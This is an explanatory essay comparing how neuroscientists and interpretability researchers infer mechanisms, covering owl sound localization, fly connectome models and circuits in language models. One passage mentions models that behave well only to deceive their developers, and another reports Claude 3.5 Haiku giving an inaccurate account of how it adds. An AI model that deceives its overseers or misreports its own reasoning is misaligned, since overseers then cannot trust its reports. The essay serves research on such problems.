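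David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that most cells in the first visual area of the cat's cortex respond best to a bar of light at a particular angle. They proposed that each of these cells receives excitation from a row of cells that respond to small spots, so that only a bar lying along the row excites enough of them at once. In a rival model, inhibitory cells with no preferred angle suppress the response to bars at the wrong angle. Sejnowski and colleagues report that blocking inhibition with drugs makes some cells partly lose their preference, which the row alone doesn't explain. But nobody had found the inhibitory cells that the rival model required. A third model kept the row and added inhibition from cells that do have preferred angles. All three models would let a cat tell a vertical bar from a horizontal one. In 1988, 25 years after the question arose, physiologists still hadn't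 agreed on an answer.

The speed of neurons also constrains models of the brain. If a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, then someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this argument in 1982 against models that work through thousands of steps one after another, though it doesn't count against models that carry out that many at the same time.

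Recordings show when a neuron is active, but they may not show what its activity is for. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski trained a small network to compute the curvature of a surface from its shading. When they tested its hidden units with bars of light, most responded like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the cat, which many people take to be edge detectors. But nobody had trained the network to detect edges, and some of these units signalled to the output layer whether the surface bulged outwards or inwards. Lehky and Sejnowski could see this only by tracing where the units sent their signals. Their model shows only that cells with these responses could compute curvature, and they did not conclude that the cat's cells do.

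Lesions and stimulation help distinguish cells that contribute to a task from cells that are merely active during it. In the late 1980s William Newsome and Edmond Paré damaged part of a visual area called MT in monkeys, and the animals became worse at judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Newsome, Daniel Salzman and Kenneth Britten then stimulated small groups of MT neurons that preferred a particular direction, and the monkeys more often reported motion in that direction. Neither intervention should have had these effects if MT's activity had been a by-product of processing elsewhere.

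### How owls and gerbils locate a sound

An animal can tell where a sound comes from partly because it reaches one ear before the other. The difference is greatest when the source is directly to one side. For a head 0.2 m wide, with sound travelling at 343 m/s, it is about

0.2 m ÷ 343 m/s = 0.00058 s, or 0.58 ms

This treats the sound as going straight through the head, although the path around it is somewhat longer. For a distant source at an angle θ from straight ahead, the difference in arrival time is roughly 0.58 ms × sin θ, so moving the source one degree from the midline changes it by only 0.01 ms. People can detect a difference of about that size, even though a single nerve impulse lasts around 1 ms.

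In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could do this. It needs a row of coincidence detectors, neurons that fire most when impulses from the two ears arrive together. The nerve fibre from the left ear runs along the row in one direction, and the fibre from the right ear in the other. Since impulses take time to travel, each fibre acts as a delay line, and each detector receives its two inputs after a different pair of delays.

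Suppose there are seven detectors and an impulse takes 0.1 ms to get from one to the next. A sound on the left reaches the left ear 0.2 ms before the right. The table shows when each impulse arrives, counting from when the left ear's impulse reaches detector 1.

| Detector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left ear (ms) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
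| From the right ear (ms) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The impulses coincide at detector 5. They would coincide at detector 4 if the sound came from straight ahead, and at detector 7 if the right-ear impulse lagged by 0.6 ms. The circuit turns a difference in time into a position in the brain, so the rest of the brain only has to identify the most active detector.

Jeffress had almost no physiological evidence for this circuit, but in 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described one very like it in the barn owl, which can catch mice in the dark by ear. Fibres carrying signals from the two ears enter a nucleus in the owl's brainstem from opposite sides. Carr and Konishi recorded impulses at different depths in the nucleus and found that those from one ear arrived later at greater depths, while those from the other arrived earlier. The delay changed by about 0.16 ms over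 0.7 mm of tissue, which roughly matches the differences in when a sound reaches the owl's two ears. Neurons in the nucleus responded most when impulses from both ears arrived together.

For years many researchers assumed that mammals did the same. In a Jeffress circuit, the neurons' preferred time differences should cover the range that the animal hears. But in 2001 David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported that many neurons in the guinea pig midbrain preferred differences larger than the animal's small head could produce. Those preferred differences would be useless as labels for positions. However, the neurons' firing rates changed steeply across the range that the animal does hear, so the rate itself could indicate where a sound was.

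On this scheme, neurons on each side of the brain mostly prefer sounds from the opposite side, and the brain compares the total activity of the two groups. As a made-up example, a sound from straight ahead might make both groups fire at 50 impulses per second. If the sound moves slightly to the left, the right-hand group rises to 60 and the left-hand group falls to 40, so the brain can locate the sound without a neuron dedicated to that position.

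In 2002, Antje Brand and colleagues recorded from the part of the gerbil's brainstem where signals from the two ears first meet. When they blocked inhibition with strychnine, the neurons' preferred differences moved towards zero. Jeffress's circuit has no inhibition, so this was evidence that the gerbil's brain both sets and reads the delays differently from his circuit. Later recordings from inside the cells have cast doubt on how much the timing of inhibition contributes, and physiologists still disagree about what produces the preferred differences.

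Lesion studies also complicate the two-group scheme. A cat with damage to its auditory pathway on one side, above the brainstem, has trouble locating sounds only on the opposite side. If the brain relied entirely on comparing its left and right halves, damage to either half should impair localization on both sides. Christopher Stecker and colleagues suggested in 2005 that each half of the auditory cortex contains both kinds of neuron and can make the comparison by itself. Results from small mammals also don't settle the question for people. Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated in 2004 that the best scheme depends on head size and sound frequency, and that for large heads and higher frequencies it looks more like Jeffress's.

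Even so, electrode recordings have provided a strong case against a single scheme for all animals. Owls and gerbils both turn towards a sound, and either scheme would let them do it. Clever behavioural tests might eventually have distinguished the two schemes, but researchers who had only watched the animals turn would have had little reason to suspect that there were two.

### From a fly's wiring to its neural activity

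Detecting motion is a similar problem, because the animal has to compare what happens in two places at slightly different times. Werner Reichardt worked out a scheme for this by studying how beetles and flies turn to follow a moving pattern. It delays the signal from one light receptor and multiplies it by the signal from a neighbouring receptor. If an edge takes 50 ms to get from the first receptor to the second, and the delay is also 50 ms, the two signals coincide and the product is large. If the edge moves the other way, the signals arrive at different times and the product is small.

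Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from cells in the rabbit's retina that responded vigorously to motion in one direction and were silent when it reversed. They concluded that a delayed inhibitory signal blocks the response to motion in the opposite direction. Reichardt's scheme had passed many behavioural tests, and Sejnowski and colleagues call it realistic at the level of whole systems, but it did not specify how neurons carry out the computation.

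Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, investigated how far a wiring diagram could fill that gap. They began with a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, that other researchers had reconstructed from electron-microscope images of the fruit fly. It covers 64 types of cell in the pathways that detect motion. Lappalainen and colleagues repeated this wiring across the visual field to get a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Each unit corresponds to a neuron in the fly, and two units connect only if the neurons do. The weight of a connection is

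weight = sign × number of synapses × strength of one synapse

The modellers took the number of synapses from microscope images. They inferred whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory mostly from evidence about which chemical messengers each type of cell uses. The images do not show a synapse's strength or a neuron's response speed and resting voltage, so the modellers fitted these by training the network. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same values, which reduced the number of values to fit to 734. If every neuron could have connected to every other with any weight, there would have been more than two billion.

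They then used backpropagation to train the network to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in clips from an animated film, *Sintel*. A small second network read this estimate from the activity of the fly network's neurons at a single moment. The second network could not detect motion by itself because it had no access to earlier moments, so the fly network had to detect it. The modellers never trained either network on recordings from a fly.

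They trained 50 versions and compared the ten that did best with the results of 26 earlier physiological studies. Physiologists had established for 32 types of cell whether they respond more to light getting brighter or getting darker, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, predicting that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and that the cells feeding into them have no preferred direction. Inside the models, T4 cells detected motion by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring part of the visual field, much as Barlow and Levick had proposed for the rabbit and as voltage recordings from flies had suggested. The models also made mistakes, such as getting the Tm4 cell's response to a brief flash the wrong way round.

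Lappalainen and colleagues then tested versions of the network with some of its features removed. With the full wiring but random instead of trained values, the network still predicted which cells prefer brightening or darkening, but did badly on the direction of motion. When it had connections only between cell types, not between individual neurons, it predicted neural activity poorly even after training. With connections between individual neurons but no synapse counts, it could predict which cells respond selectively to direction but not which direction they prefer. Treating all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another made it about as bad as the version with random values.

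All of these versions used some wiring data. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with no fly wiring, to see how well the task could be done. But the units of those networks do not correspond to particular neurons, so they could not be compared with recordings cell by cell. The fly's wiring is internal evidence about the fly, not about those networks.

### What a few recordings add

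Even the full wiring and training on a task did not always determine the mechanism. In real flies, T4c, a subtype of motion detector, responds to upward motion. Among the 50 trained models, T4c preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The average task error was 5.297 for the models with the correct preference, 5.316 for those with the opposite preference and 5.357 for those with none. The error of the correct models was less than half a percent lower than that of the models with the direction reversed.

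The upward and downward models differed in two types of cell that inhibit T4c. In the upward models, Mi4 responded to brightening and Mi9 to darkening, as they do in the fly. In the downward models, these responses were reversed. An experimenter who recorded only from T4c and discarded the models that disagreed with the recordings would therefore also learn how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) simulated one network, the teacher, to stand for a brain. They gave a second network, the student, the same wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They then trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of their teachers used real wiring, one from the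 circuit that controls movement in fruit fly larvae and the other from the circuit that tracks an adult fly's heading.

The student predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly how many independent patterns are needed to describe what all the neurons do together. If thousands of neurons rise and fall in combinations of five patterns, a small sample of them can reveal which combination is present. A student without the wiring could learn to match the recorded neurons but failed to predict the others. These were simulations in which the student had exactly the right wiring and the right kind of model neuron, so the results for a living brain would probably be worse.

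Sparse wiring also makes neurons' activity easier to predict. In a separate simulation, Lappalainen and colleagues made networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict their neurons' activity from the wiring and the task. When each network had only 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85. With 80%, it fell to 0.38, because more connection strengths were unknown and there were more ways of doing the task. Adding a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

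### The worm with the known wiring

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but the map alone has not explained how the worm behaves. The same circuit can work differently when the worm is hungry, because chemicals called neuromodulators change how its neurons respond. Many of these chemicals travel between neurons that no synapse connects. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues reported stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time while recording from the others. Signals often spread differently from how the anatomy would suggest, partly because of this communication outside the synapses.

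This is a serious objection to relying on wiring alone, but few computational neuroscientists recommend doing that. The review *Connectomes* describes a simulation built from a wiring diagram as a twin of the wiring, not of the living brain, because the modeller has to assume the signs and strengths of the connections and how each neuron behaves. The worm's wiring diagram has still been useful. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, researchers who analysed it rediscovered several known circuits, and others have built models of the whole worm brain by combining the anatomy with recordings.

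A connectome can also suggest which cells to record from. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the fly's wiring to predict that six types of cell belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and respond to the orientation of what the fly sees. This is a good use of a connectome, provided that somebody then records from those cells to test the predictions.

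### Whether the detail crowds out the explanation

The psychologists Randy Gallistel and Adam King argued in 2009 that computational neuroscientists had paid too much attention to what they know about the brain and too little to what animals can do. A western scrub jay remembers what food it hid, where and when it hid it, and which stores it has already emptied. It can combine these facts in ways that nothing could have prepared it for, such as working out a route between two particular stores. Gallistel and King think this requires a memory that the brain can write to and read from, much like a computer's. They conclude that neuroscientists have missed something, because nobody has found a convincing mechanism for such a memory in the brain.

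Some critics have answered with neural networks that they say reproduce part of the jay's behaviour without such a memory, and others with networks that include one. The dispute is unresolved, but Gallistel and King are right that the absence of a known mechanism is weak evidence against an algorithm. A major success of the physiological approach supports them. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled the nerve impulse in the squid's giant axon and predicted its speed to within about 10%. Their equations fitted the idea that the membrane has channels that open and close with the voltage. A physiologist who allowed only known parts into a model would have rejected this correct idea, because nobody could observe the channels until recordings from single channels became possible decades later.

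Shimon Edelman made a different complaint in 2014, about Chris Eliasmith's attempt to build large, biologically plausible models of cognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edelman charged that Eliasmith had replaced satisfying psychological explanations with a blizzard of neurophysiological details. Someone who wants to know why people forget a telephone number after a few seconds may learn little from a simulation of two million neurons that reproduces the forgetting.

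Churchland and colleagues had already accepted the general point, writing that a model faithful in every detail would probably be as incomprehensible as the brain itself. Not everyone in the field has been so willing to leave out detail. At a symposium described in the National Academy of Sciences' *Science at the Frontier* (1992), James Bower said that the brain is so complicated that researchers have to rely on its structure to work out what is going on, whereas Koch said that biological data are necessary but not sufficient.

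The fly model is closer to Koch's position. It represents each neuron with a simple equation and leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators. The modellers kept the details relevant to each cell's role in detecting motion. A neuroscientist can require a model to agree with the data without requiring it to include all of them. Edelman's complaint is a good reason to ask what each added detail explains, but it doesn't justify letting a model contradict the anatomy.

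Philosophers also object that models tied to neurons give up multiple realisability. Churchland and colleagues agree that a known algorithm can run on another machine, but reply that the objection confuses this with whether anyone can discover the brain's algorithm without studying the brain. They think the answer to that question is probably no. They add that Marr, who thought his levels of analysis were only loosely coupled, drew heavily on neurobiology in his work.

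The barn owl illustrates the difference. Researchers had to record from the owl's brainstem to show that it uses delay lines and coincidence detectors to locate sounds. But in 1989, John Lazzaro and Carver Mead built a silicon chip that locates sounds the same way.

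## The case for using a language model's own weights and activations

Researchers had to record from owls' brains to find out how owls locate sounds. Similarly, anyone who wants to know how a language model adds two numbers should examine that model. Its weights and activations can rule out candidate algorithms, as wiring and recordings do for a brain. The explanation doesn't require findings about monkeys or people, because the evidence that constrains it comes from the model itself.

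Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They compare it to reverse-engineering a compiled program, working out what it does from the machine code alone.

Proponents of using a model's weights and activations think behaviour leaves too much out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that talking to a model can teach us only so much, since even neuroscientists can't report all the details of how their own brains work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, are more concerned about safety. They say that training and testing based on behaviour may not catch a model that behaves well only to deceive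 its developers. But they think it is unclear whether current methods of looking inside a model can deal with such cases.

### Access to a brain and to a model

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the ways his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. Beckmann and Queloz add in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that researchers can measure and repeat a model's training.

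| | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | A wiring diagram usually leaves out how strong each connection is | The model's files contain every weight |
| Recording | Electrodes and microscopes reach some of the neurons, with noise | A program can save every activation for any number of inputs |
| Repetition | Synapses tire, neurons change and electrodes have to come out | The same input gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences |
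| Intervention | Drugs, lesions and light-controlled neurons allow some changes | A researcher can change any weight or activation and then restore it |
| Sharing | Every animal has a different brain | Any number of laboratories can study identical copies |
| History | Nobody can replay an animal's life | Developers can save the model at each stage and repeat the training |

Having a language model's weights makes a big difference because researchers don't have to fit any missing values. Researchers modelling the fly's visual system had to fit the values that the wiring diagram left out, and some of their networks ended up with the wrong mechanism.

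Some of Olah's other advantages apply mainly to networks that recognise images. These networks reuse the same weights across the image, so the early layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for Olah and his colleagues to study one by one. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has more than 14,000 in each of its 32 layers.

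The advantage of sharing a model also depends on its developer. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on the same model.

Olah made his case to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an account by a neuroscientist who attended, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so researchers who can't understand the models probably won't understand brains either. The neuroscientist agreed but thought Olah had misjudged his audience, many of whom want to understand animals rather than intelligent systems in general. That reply is reasonable, because the advantages Olah described help researchers explain language models, and the results might not explain anything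 about an animal such as a worm.

Complete access to a model's weights and activations doesn't by itself explain what the model computes. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that engineers understand the chips and the matrix multiplications very well but often can't say what procedure a model uses to solve a problem. Reading the weights one at a time rarely helps, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out what information each part carries.

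### The interchange intervention

One such experiment is the interchange intervention, which replaces a part's activations on one input with its activations on another. Researchers often study language models using a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for completing such sentences in GPT-2, an early language model.

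Suppose a researcher suspects that some part of a model helps to choose the name. She runs the model on a second sentence, "When Tom and Alice went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and saves that part's activations. Then she runs the model on the first sentence, but replaces the part's activations with the saved ones. Everything downstream runs as usual on the new values.

The right answer is the first name in the first sentence but the second name in the second sentence, so the result can show whether the part carries the name itself or only its position. If it carries the name, the model should now answer "Alice". If it carries only the position, the model should pick the second name in the first sentence, "John". If the answer is still "Mary", the part may carry neither, or other parts may have compensated for the change. Ablation would be less informative here, because a wrong answer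 would show that the part mattered but not what it carried.

One pair of sentences could give the predicted answer by luck, so researchers use many pairs and calculate a success rate:

success rate = pairs in which the swap gives the predicted answer ÷ all pairs tested

The "part" can be one neuron, a set of components or a pattern spread over many units. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give a formula for swapping only a pattern:

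new activations = **h**ₒ + **R**(**R**ᵀ**h**₍c₎ − **R**ᵀ**h**ₒ)

Here **h**ₒ is the list of activations on the original input, **h**₍c₎ is the list on the other input, and **R** picks out the directions to swap. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 5 on the original input and 7 and 3 on the other, and the researcher thinks that only their sum matters. Replacing the original sum of 8 with the other sum of 10, while keeping the original difference, gives activations of 4 and 6. A training procedure searches for the directions that work best, and the researcher then tests them on new pairs of inputs.

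Feucht and colleagues used this method to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months. They took the activations that seemed to carry "October" from "six months after October" and put them into "two months after April". If those activations carry the starting month, the model should add two months to October and answer "December". This is a good test because December is the right answer to neither question. Such swaps succeeded more than 95% of the time just before a step in layer 18. Just after that step, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had by then combined the month with the number.

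A successful swap shows that a part carries some information, but not that the part can do the whole task. To test whether a set of components is sufficient, researchers leave it working normally and fix everything else at its average activation over many inputs. They then measure how much of the model's performance survives. For Mary and John, a convenient measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define a set's faithfulness as

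faithfulness = (score with only the set working − score with nothing working) ÷ (score of the whole model − score with nothing working)

Suppose the whole model scores "Mary" 4 points above the alternative, the set alone scores it 3.6 points above, and a model with every component fixed scores the two equally. The set's faithfulness is then 3.6 ÷ 4, or 0.9. Researchers also disable the set and leave everything else working. If the rest of the model still scores "Mary" 3 points above the alternative, the set was sufficient, but the model can also do the task without it.

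The smallest sufficient set is the one with the fewest components that still reaches the level of faithfulness the researcher requires. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) similarly defines a circuit as the minimal part of a model that is faithful to its behaviour on a task. Finding the true minimum is usually impractical, because even 100 components have about 10³⁰ possible subsets. Arora and colleagues instead estimated each neuron's contribution and kept the neurons with the highest scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness when the model had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

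### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most people learn at school to work out 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, does this sum.

Because Haiku's neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a replacement for them, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often describe what makes one active, such as a number ending in 9. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, so they added terms to make up the difference. They took the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, directly from Haiku. They could then trace which features had influenced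 one another and the answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports two main paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the answer Haiku gives.

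The researchers also asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. But when they traced the answer it gave just before this explanation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no knowledge of its own method.

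Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The researchers observed Haiku's answer and its explanation directly. They also measured how active each feature was on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the claim that one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 doesn't rest on a single example. The links between features are less certain because they come from the replacement, not Haiku itself. The researchers also named the features and grouped similar ones by hand.

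To check the links, the researchers changed features in Haiku and looked at its output. In one test, Haiku had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature affects the last digit, even in text that doesn't look like a sum.

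Tests on 36 + 59 gave a more mixed result. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The last digit seems to have its own path, but the account doesn't fully explain the effect of disturbing it.

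The conclusion that Haiku didn't carry the 1 is also an inference. Lindsey and colleagues found a different route to the answer and no sign of the school method, but their tools could have missed something. They say they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful cases show only a small fraction of what the model does. The addition case is good evidence that a model's description of its method can be wrong, but it isn't a complete account of how Haiku adds.

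### Later work on addition

Researchers outside Anthropic have since looked for similar mechanisms in models with published weights. Arora and colleagues repeated a different example from Lindsey and colleagues' paper, in which a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Without training a replacement model, they found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that handle single steps, such as getting from a city to its state. This result makes it less likely that the steps found in Haiku were a product of the replacement model, though it doesn't test the addition features.

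Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses the same addition mechanism for several tasks. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They showed this by moving activations between tasks. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated question about months. Activations from "six months after August" often made it answer a sum with "14", though sometimes with "114".

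Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Groups of these neurons each represent the sum as a position in a repeating cycle. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position in a cycle of 10, so that cycle gives the last digit, while a cycle of 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even. Longer cycles help distinguish 14 from 24. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Llama's addition circuit as several parallel computations that are ambiguous separately but give a definite answer together. The same is true of Haiku's two paths. However, Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the cycles tenfold to control the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

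A third study found something closer to carrying. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, add three ten-digit numbers. They trained probes, which are simple programs that try to read a quantity from a model's activations. The results suggested that the model doesn't store the carry as a whole number but estimates a continuous quantity and then rounds it down:

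carry potential = (sum of the next column to the right) ÷ 10 + (sum of the column after that) ÷ 100 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If a carry potential is really 0.98 but the model estimates it as 1.02, the model will carry when it shouldn't, and the digit will be one too high. Wen and colleagues also used the quantities they had decoded to correct many of the model's wrong answers.

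If Haiku does something similar, its explanation would be wrong about the steps but right that there is a carry. The study of Qwen can't settle whether Haiku does, because it used a different model and a harder task. Small networks trained only on arithmetic can differ from both models. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes one that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through one column after another.

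*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) is the most sceptical of these studies. It calls Lindsey and colleagues' results suggestive, not definitive. Dalton studied Olmo-3, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of its training, and was able to read the carry from the model's activations using probes. Dalton then chose 64 pairs of sums in which changing the carry into one column should change only one digit of the answer, and swapped activations between the two sums in each pair.

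Replacing whole activations never produced the predicted answer. Swapping only the pattern that seemed to encode the information produced it in 1.6% of cases in an early version of the model and 12.5% in the final one. Dalton's tests therefore show that reading a quantity from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it as the researcher supposes. They don't show how Olmo adds. Olmo may not use a separate carry, which would fit what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, or Dalton may have made the swaps in the wrong place. The tests also don't examine the two paths in Haiku, because Olmo is a different model and was writing out its working.

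### What behaviour contributes

All these experiments depend on behaviour, because the success rate of a swap and the faithfulness of a circuit are both measured from the model's answers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, conclude that the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches is "at best, misleading". They accept that success at a task doesn't show which algorithm a model uses, since many algorithms can do the same task. But they complain that researchers who study the insides of models often overlook what else they can learn from behaviour.

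A mechanism explains something a model does, so researchers have to find out what the model does. If a researcher believes that a model picks the indirect object when it actually picks whichever name occurs once, she will misdescribe the circuit she finds. Testing the model on sentences where these are different names would reveal the mistake. Observing behaviour can also uncover new things to explain, such as Haiku's inaccurate description of its own method.

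Williams and colleagues also argue that careful behavioural studies can narrow the possible mechanisms. Like Marr, they recommend looking for an algorithm's signature in unusual cases and in the way performance breaks down. Wen and colleagues recorded an example in Qwen's errors. If Qwen rounds a noisy estimate, it should make most of its mistakes when the carry potential is close to a whole number, and it did. Someone with no access to the weights could look for that pattern in the answers.

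This is a large concession to researchers who work from behaviour. Their work helps to find mechanisms, and a proposed circuit that predicts the wrong errors is doubtful however neat it looks. It also supports Holtzman and Tan's complaint that the field undervalues prompting, and Williams and colleagues cite them as reaching a similar view. But Williams and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence about mechanisms to combine with evidence from inside the model, and don't claim that it can identify the parts by itself.

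Llama often gives the wrong answer to questions such as what month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took activations from questions it had got wrong and inserted them into ordinary sums. The model then gave the correct total, such as 30 for October (month 10) plus 20, in 63% of cases. It had often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month, which the wrong answers alone would not have shown.

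## Whether an account drawn from behaviour counts as mechanistic

Someone who saw only Llama's wrong answers about months could have guessed that it added correctly and then failed to name the month, but could not have said which parts of Llama carry out those steps. Philosophers of science disagree about whether an account that gives the steps but not the parts explains anything. Most of their examples come from cells and human psychology, but their definitions apply to any system with parts.

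### Mechanisms, descriptions and sketches

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". One of their examples is how a nerve cell's voltage rises. Positive charge spreading along the cell repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped part of a protein in the membrane. This part turns and opens a channel, another part of the protein lets only sodium through, and sodium ions flow in. The explanation identifies a thing and what it does at each step, and each step produces the next. If nobody can say how one step leads to the next, the explanation has a gap there.

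Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted the speed of the nerve impulse but did not specify what opens the membrane's ion channels. Weiskopf (2011) reports in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that Carl Craver treats their equation for the membrane's conductance as a description, not an explanation. The difference is how many "what if" questions a model can be used to answer. The equations predict how the impulse will behave under some unusual conditions, but not what would happen if the charged helix that helps open a channel lost its charge.

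An explanation can also be incomplete, or complete and false. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells build proteins by joining amino acids. It showed where the joining happens and what supplies the energy, but not what puts the amino acids in the right order. Machamer and colleagues call an account with such gaps a mechanism sketch. In 1954 James Watson proposed filling the gap by suggesting that RNA has holes of different shapes, each fitting a different amino acid, so that the order of the holes determines the order of the amino acids. The idea was plausible but wrong. The RNA where proteins form turned out to be very similar in species with very different DNA, so it couldn't contain the holes for their different proteins.

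Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* rates explanations on two scales. One runs from a sketch to a complete account of the mechanism. The other runs from "how possibly" to "how actually", and a model moves along it as evidence accumulates that the system works that way. Watson's holes were far along the first scale but not very far along the second.

### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011) propose a test for mathematical models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. A model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to the mechanism's components, activities or organisation, and the dependencies between those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations between the components.

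A formula can predict every output of a network and still fail the test, as the two exclusive-or networks show. The formula "output = OR minus AND" predicts every output of both networks when they are intact. In network A, each term corresponds to a hidden unit, and the minus sign corresponds to a negative connection. Deleting AND from the formula therefore predicts what A outputs without its AND unit, which is 0, 1, 1, 1. In network B, the terms correspond to no part of the network. Removing a hidden unit from B gives 0, 0, 1, 0 or 0, 1, 0, 0, and deleting a term from the formula gives neither. The formula therefore explains how A works but only summarises what B does.

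A claim about how a language model works has to map onto that model's own components. Mapping onto the brain matters only when someone offers the language model as an explanation of human language. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) examines this use.

### The argument from roles and parts

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler abilities, which the philosopher Robert Cummins called functional analysis. One of his examples is the afterimage that you see on a wall after looking at a bright light. It seems to shrink as you walk towards the wall. The analysis is that the visual system registers the size of the image on the retina, estimates the distance to the wall, and combines them:

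apparent width ≈ angle covered on the retina × distance

An afterimage covers a fixed patch of the retina. If that patch spans a visual angle of 0.05 radians, the afterimage looks 10 cm wide on a wall 2 m away and 5 cm wide on a wall 1 m away. The analysis doesn't identify which parts of the brain are involved.

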